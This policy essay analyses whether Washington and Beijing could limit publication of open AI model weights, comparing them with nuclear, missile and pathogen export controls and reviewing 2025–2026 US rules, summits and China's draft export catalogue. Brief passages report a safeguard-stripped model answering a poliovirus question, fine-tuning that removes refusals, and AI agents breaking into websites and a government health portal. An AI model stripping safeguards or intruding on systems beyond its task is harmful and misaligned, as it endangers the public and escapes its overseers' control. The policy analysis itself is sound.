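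The interests of the United States and China overlap most on contagious disease, where nobody has shown that models give novices much help. Models have clearly helped hackers, but the two governments' interests diverge there. Most attackers in the public reports of 2026 had links to China, and most of their victims were outside China. In early December Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* reported that the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority had blamed a known Chinese group for an attack on the foreign ministry. The firms that publish such findings are mainly American, South Korean and Taiwanese, and they see their own customers' networks, so attacks on Chinese organisations are probably more common than the reports suggest.

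The United States and China largely share an interest in stopping the Afghan branch of Islamic State, which killed 13 American service members in Kabul in 2021 and bombed a hotel there popular with Chinese visitors the next year. But the two governments do not always agree on who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which Beijing blames for violence in Xinjiang, off one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. Beijing objected strongly. Similarly, if a group broke through China's internet censorship, American officials might see its members as activists, while Beijing would probably call the breach an attack on a government system.

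An agreement limited to non-state actors would also not address Washington's most immediate complaint. If Chinese firms stopped publishing their strongest weights, a group working for the Chinese state could presumably still get the models directly from the firms. American officials would be asked to support an agreement that kept such models from criminals in Seoul or Moscow but left Vapor Panda as well equipped as before.

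## Publishing weights compared with exporting controlled goods

Open weights go to no particular customer, so the older regimes' methods are awkward to apply to them. How well those methods would work depends partly on how a weights file differs from the goods on the control lists, and partly on a clause in export law that exempts published information.

### From a centrifuge part to a weights file

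| | Can officials count it? | Can customs stop it? | Does use consume it? | Can the supplier get it back? | Can investigators trace it to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge part | Yes | Yes, if they recognise it | It wears out | Sometimes | Often |
| Missile engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one flight | Until launch | Usually |
| Pathogen culture | Only the vials sold | Seldom, since a vial fits in a pocket | No, the user can grow more | Not with any certainty | To the first buyer |
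| Technical drawing | Not the copies | Paper sometimes, email hardly ever | No | No | To the first recipient |
| Published weights | Downloads, but not later copies | No | No | No | Rarely |

An enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges whose parts break and wear out, so the buyer keeps going back to its suppliers. Inspectors can compare the parts a plant received with the machines it has installed. A supplier can sometimes reclaim its goods. Under the guidelines the IAEA circulated in 2016, if inspections become impossible and the buyer rejects any substitute for them, the buyer should return the supplied items and any listed items derived from them on request.

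A rocket engine can be used for only one flight, so Russia could limit India's supply by selling it seven finished engines and keeping the production technology. A developer that publishes model weights cannot limit supply this way, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

A pathogen culture is more like a weights file, because a laboratory can grow any amount from one vial. In 1994, US Senate investigators used the American Type Culture Collection's records to list the strains Iraq had received, but by then Iraq had produced its own stocks.

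Drawings, like weights, are easy to copy, and nobody could recall the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. But his customers still needed machine shops and thousands of parts, and the parts found on the ship BBC China helped expose his network. Under the IAEA's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines*, suppliers should consider whether weak export controls in the buyer's country might let a "replica" of the goods go elsewhere. But copying a machine tool takes skill and a factory, while any computer can copy a weights file perfectly.

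Export controls can still hinder some attackers after a model's weights are public. Someone using the model to make a biological weapon would usually still need supplies on the Australia Group's control lists. A hacker using it needs only a computer and an internet connection, so there is no later shipment for customs to stop.

The use of a model is hard to trace too. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, investigators can trace shipments, emails and meetings, but prompts to a public model leave little evidence that others could find independently. A company that hosts a model has logs of its use, but no outsider has logs when someone runs downloaded weights.

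### The public-domain exemption

The nuclear group's dual-use annex controls the technology associated with an item as strictly as the item itself, as far as each country's law allows. But a note in the annex, which South Africa reproduced in its own regulations, exempts information "in the public domain" and basic scientific research. The missile regime's annex has nearly the same note. Both define the public domain as technology or software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction in either.

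The American rule is more detailed. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the main export regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Examples include libraries, subscriptions available to anyone, conferences open to the interested public, and posting on a public website. The rule also covers manuscripts submitted to journals for publication. The section does not require owners to ask permission before publishing.

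If a rule required an export licence for a certain model's weights, a firm would need one to email the file to a laboratory abroad, but not to post it on Hugging Face, where that laboratory and everyone else could download it. The exemption for published files would not apply if the model's terms of use forbade users to pass on copies, but open-weight developers generally allow copying.

The exemption made sense for drawings because firms kept the valuable ones secret for commercial reasons. The published material was mostly general science, which officials could not have recalled anyway. The exemption also protects free speech, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an expression of the First Amendment's concern for free access to information. Open-weight developers, however, spend large sums on a finished product and then publish it, so the exemption can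 no longer rely on firms to keep valuable technology secret.

The regimes were designed to control private transfers, and they exempt publication. An agreement on open weights would have to restrict publication, so the two governments would have to narrow the exemptions, including the one for published open-source technology in China's draft, as well as add weights to their existing control lists.

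American law makes two exceptions to the rule that published material is free of export controls. Some published encryption software remains controlled unless the developer meets extra conditions. Files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame also remain controlled. The gun file is the better analogy for weights because it works as soon as someone loads it, without teaching the user anything. But the exception for gun files has had limited practical effect. People downloaded the plans for the first well-known printed pistol more than 100,000 times in 2013 before the US government had them taken down, and copies kept circulating.

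The encryption controls have an even less encouraging history. *Curbing Code*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the Center for Data Innovation treats them as a cautionary tale for controls on open-source AI. The Clinton administration loosened them in 1996, after they had hurt American firms "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". A year earlier, MIT Press had printed the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. The analogy with AI is limited because few organisations can train a leading model, whereas a few skilled programmers anywhere could write strong encryption software. It will become stronger as training gets cheaper.

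At least one government has applied export controls to publishing. In 2012 the Dutch authorities required the virologist Ron Fouchier to apply for an export licence before publishing experiments that showed how bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier argued that the work was basic research, but he applied and the government granted the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015. The case shows that a licence to publish is legally conceivable, at least in Europe, but that it may achieve little, since the paper appeared in full.

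### The American rule of January 2025

In the last week of President Biden's term, the US Commerce Department issued its first general export control on AI weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau considered computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Exporters would need a licence for every destination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, officials would normally approve transfers to companies based in a short list of allied countries and refuse the rest.

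The bureau worried most about theft, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Published weights can travel just as fast, yet the rule exempted them. The bureau said this was consistent with its general practice and cited a 2024 report from another part of the Commerce Department. According to CEPA, that report advised against restricting the open weights then available but recommended that the government keep the ability to do so later.

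The exemption also weakened the control on closed models. ArentFox Schiff notes that the rule did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a firm had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt, even those above the original threshold. The bureau was in effect applying the foreign availability test, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. As the law firm describes it, the exemption applied regardless of who had published the stronger model, so a Chinese release could have exempted American weights from American control.

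Models that a firm built from open weights were mostly exempt too. The rule would have covered such a model only if its developer had added at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, or more if the leading open model was very large. Fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule did claim authority over closed weights trained abroad on controlled American chips, a far wider reach over foreign models than American export law had before.

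None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections concerned open weights. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke disapprovingly of Washington's debate a year earlier over banning open-weight models, and Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted him as opposing export controls on them. So neither the administration that wrote the rule nor the one that withdrew it had restricted open releases.

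### Why a breach would be easy to see

One advantage of a limit on publication over the older controls is that there would be few capable suppliers to restrain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The two governments therefore have legal authority over roughly nine-tenths of the computing power that could be used to train a leading model.

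A release is also public, unlike a missile shipment or a secret germ programme. If a Chinese or American firm posted a model in breach of an agreement, journalists would report it the same day. The other government could not undo the release, but it could let its own firms breach the agreement too. Developers publish new models every few months, so that response might come within months. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the agreement even after one dangerous model is out, provided that it still wants to prevent the next one.

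Anyone can also test the published file, whereas no government could run such a test on a rival's missile. According to Tech Policy Press, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, whose safeguards someone had removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The Cambridge experiment showed that an answer does not prove a novice could follow it. But officials in both countries could ask the same model the same questions, and compare a short digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that their copies were identical.

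Even when a breach is visible, it may be hard to prove who was responsible. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong language model online, and the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. A government that wanted to break an agreement quietly could arrange a similar leak and deny involvement. Firms could also dispute test results, since scores depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's abilities.

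### Four ways around the restraint

Suppliers outside a restriction can fill the gap it leaves. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The next day the Chinese firm Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model of its own. An essay in Lawfare calls Z.ai's release the market's reply. Z.ai was almost certainly building the model before the order, but its release still gave customers a model they could download when the American ones were withdrawn.

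A US–China agreement would bind Z.ai but not Rio, though Rio built its model on Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. If Chinese firms stopped publishing stronger weights, many apparent suppliers would have nothing better to build on. The suppliers that matter are the much smaller number that can train a strong model from scratch.

Weights can also spread through theft. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. An agreement limiting releases would make theft more rewarding, since thieves have little reason to steal weights that the owner is about to publish. Firms that had planned to publish would need the kind of security closed developers already try to maintain.

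A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a group trains its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. A rule that covers only weights does not stop distillation, and a developer outside the agreement could distil a closed model and publish the result. The company hosting the closed model can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. If it also blocks questions about weapons, that knowledge should be harder to copy than general skill.

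Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year, which increases the number of possible suppliers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, and Gomes cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30 percent a year. If both trends continued, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $25 million in a year, $6 million in two years and $1.5 million in three. An agreement between two countries might then hold back the newest models for a while, but not models as capable as today's $100 million model.

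### What four to seven months would buy

Suppose a Chinese firm finishes a dangerous model on 1 January 2027 and withholds it, and a holdout supplier publishes an equally capable one four to seven months later. Withholding then keeps attackers from getting a model that capable until some date between May and August. The four-to-seven-month range is AISI's estimate of open models' lag in cyber skills, so it is only a stand-in for the gap between the Chinese firm and the holdout.

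The benefit of delaying publication depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they start work on 1 January and need *T* months, publishing the weights that day leaves them exposed for *T* months. Delaying publication by *L* months cuts this to *T* − *L* months, or to zero if *L* is longer than *T*. The times in the second column are illustrative.

| Defence | Months needed | Months exposed if the firm publishes at once | If a holdout publishes after 4 months | If a holdout publishes after 7 months |
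|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in widely used software and install the fix | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Make and store a vaccine against a known disease | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Replace old computers in hospitals | 24 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| None known | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Delay is most valuable for software, because a model that can find a flaw can also help repair it, and developers with early access can start before attackers do. With its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also sought time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the most advanced weights spread. But delay helps only if people use the time. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many victims had not installed it.

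Vaccines are a harder case. A government can prepare for a disease it has identified, as the United States has done by storing enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A few months could help to finish such a stockpile, but are of little use if nobody knows which pathogen an attacker will choose. Protective equipment and better checks on synthetic DNA orders would help against more diseases, and a government could work on both without waiting for a particular AI model.

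Delay would also hurt defenders, because hospitals, small firms and academics who cannot get the strongest closed models would wait four to seven months for an open one too. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes staged release, in which an agency must approve the weights before publication. A government could use such a stage to set a publication date once the most urgent repairs are done, which would harm ordinary users less than a permanent ban.

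According to an article in Just Security, export controls are unlikely to succeed in AI once open releases have spread innovation around the world, though they may buy time. The article is about which country leads in AI, and a few months may matter little to that contest. Delay can matter more against terrorists, because the police may break up a group before it gets the model. But new groups form, and the model may be public by then.

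If dangerous abilities kept growing and the holdout stayed equally far behind, withholding weights would delay attackers' access to each new ability by four to seven months. That delay would disappear if the holdout caught up, which cheaper training makes more likely.

### Computing power as the counterpart of fissile material

Joe Khawam, a lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is computing power. Its counterpart in the nuclear regime is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb.

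The comparison has some merit because AI chips are physical goods that customs officers can count, a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. The rule of January 2025 rated chips by performance, with Nvidia's H100 at about 15,800 units. It let each customer outside the most restricted countries receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. For most countries, officials would normally approve licences up to a national total of 790 million units over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, while 1,700 would take nearly five years.

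Research needs far fewer chips than a full training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some important ideas show their value only in large experiments, which are easier to detect. Even so, a country could improve its methods on a few chips and then need fewer chips for the final training run.

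The largest difference is that every bomb needs its own fissile material, while a copy of a model doesn't need the chips used to train it. An AI data centre is like an enrichment plant whose product anyone can duplicate for free. Chip controls can limit who becomes a supplier, but they do much less to restrict people who download a finished model, especially since, as Gomes points out, ordinary computers can already run compressed versions of smaller models.

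Smuggling is also a problem. Gomes cites an American case against a network that shipped at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips with false paperwork between October 2024 and May 2025. He proposes chips with built-in controls that could report or limit large unapproved workloads, and an international body with a role like the IAEA's. These measures would be more useful than customs checks alone, but millions of older chips lack such features, and owners would have to trust whoever received the reports.

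Politics may be the greater obstacle. The Soviet Union and the United States joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group together as suppliers, whereas the United States has used chip controls against China since October 2022, partly to slow its military. China also makes AI chips. When the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the January 2025 rule, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. A country refused American chips could buy from Huawei, so limiting training in third countries would require China's cooperation as a supplier, much as the nuclear exporters needed France's.

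## What Washington and Beijing have done about releases

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. Their officials have begun a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious accidents. Their public statements about the talks are general, but each government has continued to make its own rules about what firms may release.

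### From Beijing to Washington

On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to a Reuters report published by TechCentral. This is the clearest official American statement of the interest that the argument by precedent relies on.

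The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos, a closed American model that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets, and Bessent was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems. A protocol for models like Mythos could rely on the developer to screen its customers, but that does not work for weights that anyone can download.

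Bessent also said he did not think China would be discussing AI if it were ahead. He wanted the United States to set the practices and values and "then roll those out to the world". Beijing is unlikely to describe the talks that way. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported its subject as AI governance, which is much broader than a protocol against terrorists.

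The following month Bessent named a different danger, saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government can compete with a rival and still want to keep a technology from terrorists, but the two aims are in tension once the rival's firms are the ones publishing the technology.

Xi visited Washington in late September. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but CBS News reported no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the wider talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

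The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, though much about it was still undecided in the autumn. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites in either country. OpenAI's agents had already done this to Hugging Face, and Australia blamed another for a breach of a government health portal. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their firms report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

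Such a channel suits accidents at companies that run their own models. If a criminal uses downloaded weights, the developer has nothing to report, so the first warning would probably come from the victims. The channel could still help the two governments trace an attack or keep one from blaming the other for it, but it would not prevent the release that made the attack possible.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He argued that China is near enough to the Americans to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

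### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting. These would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Sharing testing methods could matter for open weights, but it does not commit anyone to withhold a model that fails.

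Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent later defended the restriction, saying it made no sense to ban the sale of chips that Chinese firms could rent abroad. When the two presidents met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their governments had a new dispute over computing power.

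That morning Trump told the APEC leaders, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". He conceded that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an enormous risk. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's worry about innovation with Xi's about human control.

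Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, gives a short account of the bilateral meeting, citing the official news agency Xinhua. It reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The remarks it attributes to Trump concern Taiwan and the relationship in general, and it mentions no agreement on AI.

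Trump's version went further. On 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails. NPR linked his change of position to a series of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

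Bessent also said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which decisions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Like the earlier understanding on nuclear weapons, this promise concerns how the two armed forces use their own systems and has little bearing on what firms publish.

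Trump's rejection of "globalist" rules is compatible with his promise of guardrails with Xi. He seems to object to international bodies and to rules that would bind American firms, but to be more open to an arrangement between two leaders. The nuclear suppliers also began as a small, confidential group. Beijing, at least in public, prefers a wider arrangement. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, so it may want any bilateral understanding to lead to a broader one.

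The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three adopted a joint declaration. Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction* quotes their promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The clauses it quotes also cover oil products, the International Criminal Court and UN reform, but not AI. The three governments can evidently still name nuclear proliferation as a common concern, even though the war in Ukraine is unresolved.

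However, they set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also reports that Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but that China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could end the same way, since Taiwan was also on the agenda in Shenzhen.

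The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December (The Insider, *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20*, 2026), where Trump and Xi may meet for the fourth time in the year. A wider agreement looks unlikely, since a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

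### American rules for closed models

On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that asked American firms to submit new models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the testing focused on whether a model could exploit weaknesses in software. According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Anthropic released Fable, reportedly a safer version of Mythos, almost immediately afterwards without going through the testing period. The paper's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China.

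The Commerce Department responded with the order of 12 June that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The order applied to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the department lifted it after about three weeks of consultations. FDD complains that such reversals weaken trust and drive American firms towards Chinese models. The episode still showed that the US government was ready to use export law against a model that stayed on its developer's servers.

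In August the administration settled on a gentler arrangement, under which companies may submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, since it depends on a firm's willingness to cooperate with Washington.

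US officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. One would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The government also discussed an official warning against using the models. These measures would mostly affect customers in the United States and would have little effect on people elsewhere who downloaded the same files.

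Washington also has reasons to support American-made open models. In September Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more of them to compete with China, and that Chinese firms distil American closed models (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

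### Openness as Chinese policy

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk. He notes that Xi's second theme was strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

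Beijing's reasons for openness are partly strategic. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power. Developers around the world improve the models at no charge, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the models offline without a foreign provider. The models are also the main thing Beijing offers developing countries through its new organisation, so stopping publication would withdraw a benefit it has already promised.

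Firms have followed their own commercial interests. Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024 but changed its policy after DeepSeek became famous by publishing its own best model. A Z.ai director said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there will not accept its online service. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. According to Chinese press reports, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish all the weights, while its managers cared more about revenue from the online service.

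Cheung and Wang record commercial reasons for withholding weights, not safety reasons. A firm that closed one model to earn more from it may therefore release the next one openly when the market changes. For the same reason, some Chinese firms would lose little from an agreement that limited publication of their strongest models.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models has little effect on security because few people have the computers to run them on a threatening scale and the United States has stronger models anyway. This argument is stronger for Kimi K3 than for cheaper models such as the DeepSeek model that Vapor Panda used.

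Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn Beijing against open weights, because officials probably trust their control of the domestic internet, but he finds it entirely possible that cyber threats to Chinese interests would. He concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, since the government allowed their release.

In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on closed and open models. According to FDD's summary of the report, weaker models would need a simple licence, and stronger ones would face closer control and monitoring. Officials also discussed criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, and treating theft or leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

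### The draft of 16 October

China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 entries to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, and 23 of them concern AI. Exporters could not sell the 14 prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence to sell the 26 restricted ones.

The prohibited entries include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They also include agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. Firms are unlikely to publish such systems, so the restricted entries matter more for open weights. For a model above the threshold, they cover the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved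 during training), the source code, the architecture and methods for speeding up training and use.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), a model is covered if it meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training took at least 10²⁶ operations | None; the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses models that use only a few of their weights at a time |
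| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 | A firm can build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The ministry names no ranking body, and one measure is enough |

A model's parameters are, for practical purposes, its weights. The second test catches models that the first one misses because of how Chinese firms save computing power. One version of Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses only about 95 billion of them for each text fragment. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of active parameters times the number of text fragments. With 40 trillion fragments, an illustrative figure, that is 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²), or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the model used all its parameters for each fragment, training would take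 about 5.8 × 10²⁶. The threshold that the Biden administration chose in 2023 and the ministry has borrowed would therefore not have covered any current Chinese model.

The two numerical tests will cover more models each year. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, but all had models near or above 1 trillion, and Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. The top-ten test differs because any one list can include only ten models, however capable models become. It is also the vaguest test, since the rankings may be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, the number of requests a model receives, training efficiency or safety. A model could therefore need a licence because it is popular or unusually safe.

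None of the three tests measures weapons-relevant capability. ChinaTalk lists separate entries on cyber capabilities and training data, but considers them aimed mainly at state security.

Accounts differ on whether the restriction covers only models trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, includes this condition, while ChinaTalk describes the three tests without it. If the condition applies, a firm might avoid the licence by training only on public text, however big its model.

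### What counts as an export

The ministry had to decide when a file counts as having left China, since a file can be in several countries at once. The table shows how a model above the threshold is treated, as far as the published accounts describe it.

| What the firm does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app, website or online service | Outside the controls |
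| Installs it on its own servers abroad | An export, but perhaps with an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign company's servers | An export that apparently needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Apparently an export, with a simplified procedure such as an automatic licence |
| Keeps offering weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Sells itself to a foreign owner | An export |

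Officials normally grant an automatic licence whenever the application is in order. The third row would affect firms such as Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. The last row follows from a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, Beijing could use export law instead, even against companies that have moved abroad.

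The fourth row matters most here, but its meaning is uncertain. The ministry exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Read loosely, this would let a firm avoid the rule by publishing its model, as American export law does. But the ministry also promises easier procedures for exports involving open-source AI, which would have little use if publication alone exempted a model, because such exports would rarely need a licence. The more natural reading is that older releases are exempt and that a new release above the threshold needs a licence, which officials will usually grant.

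On that reading, Beijing would gain a power the US government does not have. Officials could allow every release for years and then refuse one without a new law. Firms would also have to tell officials about a model before publishing it, giving them time to test it.

The proposal already has a smaller effect on exporters, who since 16 October have had to register any export of the listed technologies, including deals already under way. On the registration form, they give the recipient and the end use, neither of which exists for a public release, and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this last item may refer to open-sourcing, but leaves firms to judge for themselves whether they must report. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim rule and thinks this one is meant to gather data for the final version.

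The public had about a month to comment, until mid-November. The duty to register continues after that, until the revised catalogue takes effect. The exemption for published work gives a company with a 3-trillion-parameter model nearly ready a reason to post it before the rule is final, so the proposal may speed up some of the releases that it would later cover.

### Safety measure or trade weapon

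The ministry's spokesperson said the draft aimed to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and cited the danger from "non-state actors or malicious entities". An industry researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, told Global Times that listing AI was a new way to prevent the proliferation of technology. The timing fits a safety motive, since the ministry began consulting firms within months of the alarm over Mythos. The draft also puts the strictest limits on systems used in defence and critical infrastructure.

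Other evidence suggests commercial and bargaining motives. The same announcement covers solar cells and gene therapies. In 2020 Beijing used this catalogue to restrict algorithm exports after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, says AI, solar power and biotechnology are industries where China "holds a growing edge". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that adjusting the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. ChinaTalk itself classes the entry on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property.

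Chinese leaders may draw less of a distinction than outsiders do between protecting a model for security reasons and protecting it from competitors. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. An official who holds this view can see keeping a model from hackers and keeping it from Meta as serving the same goal.

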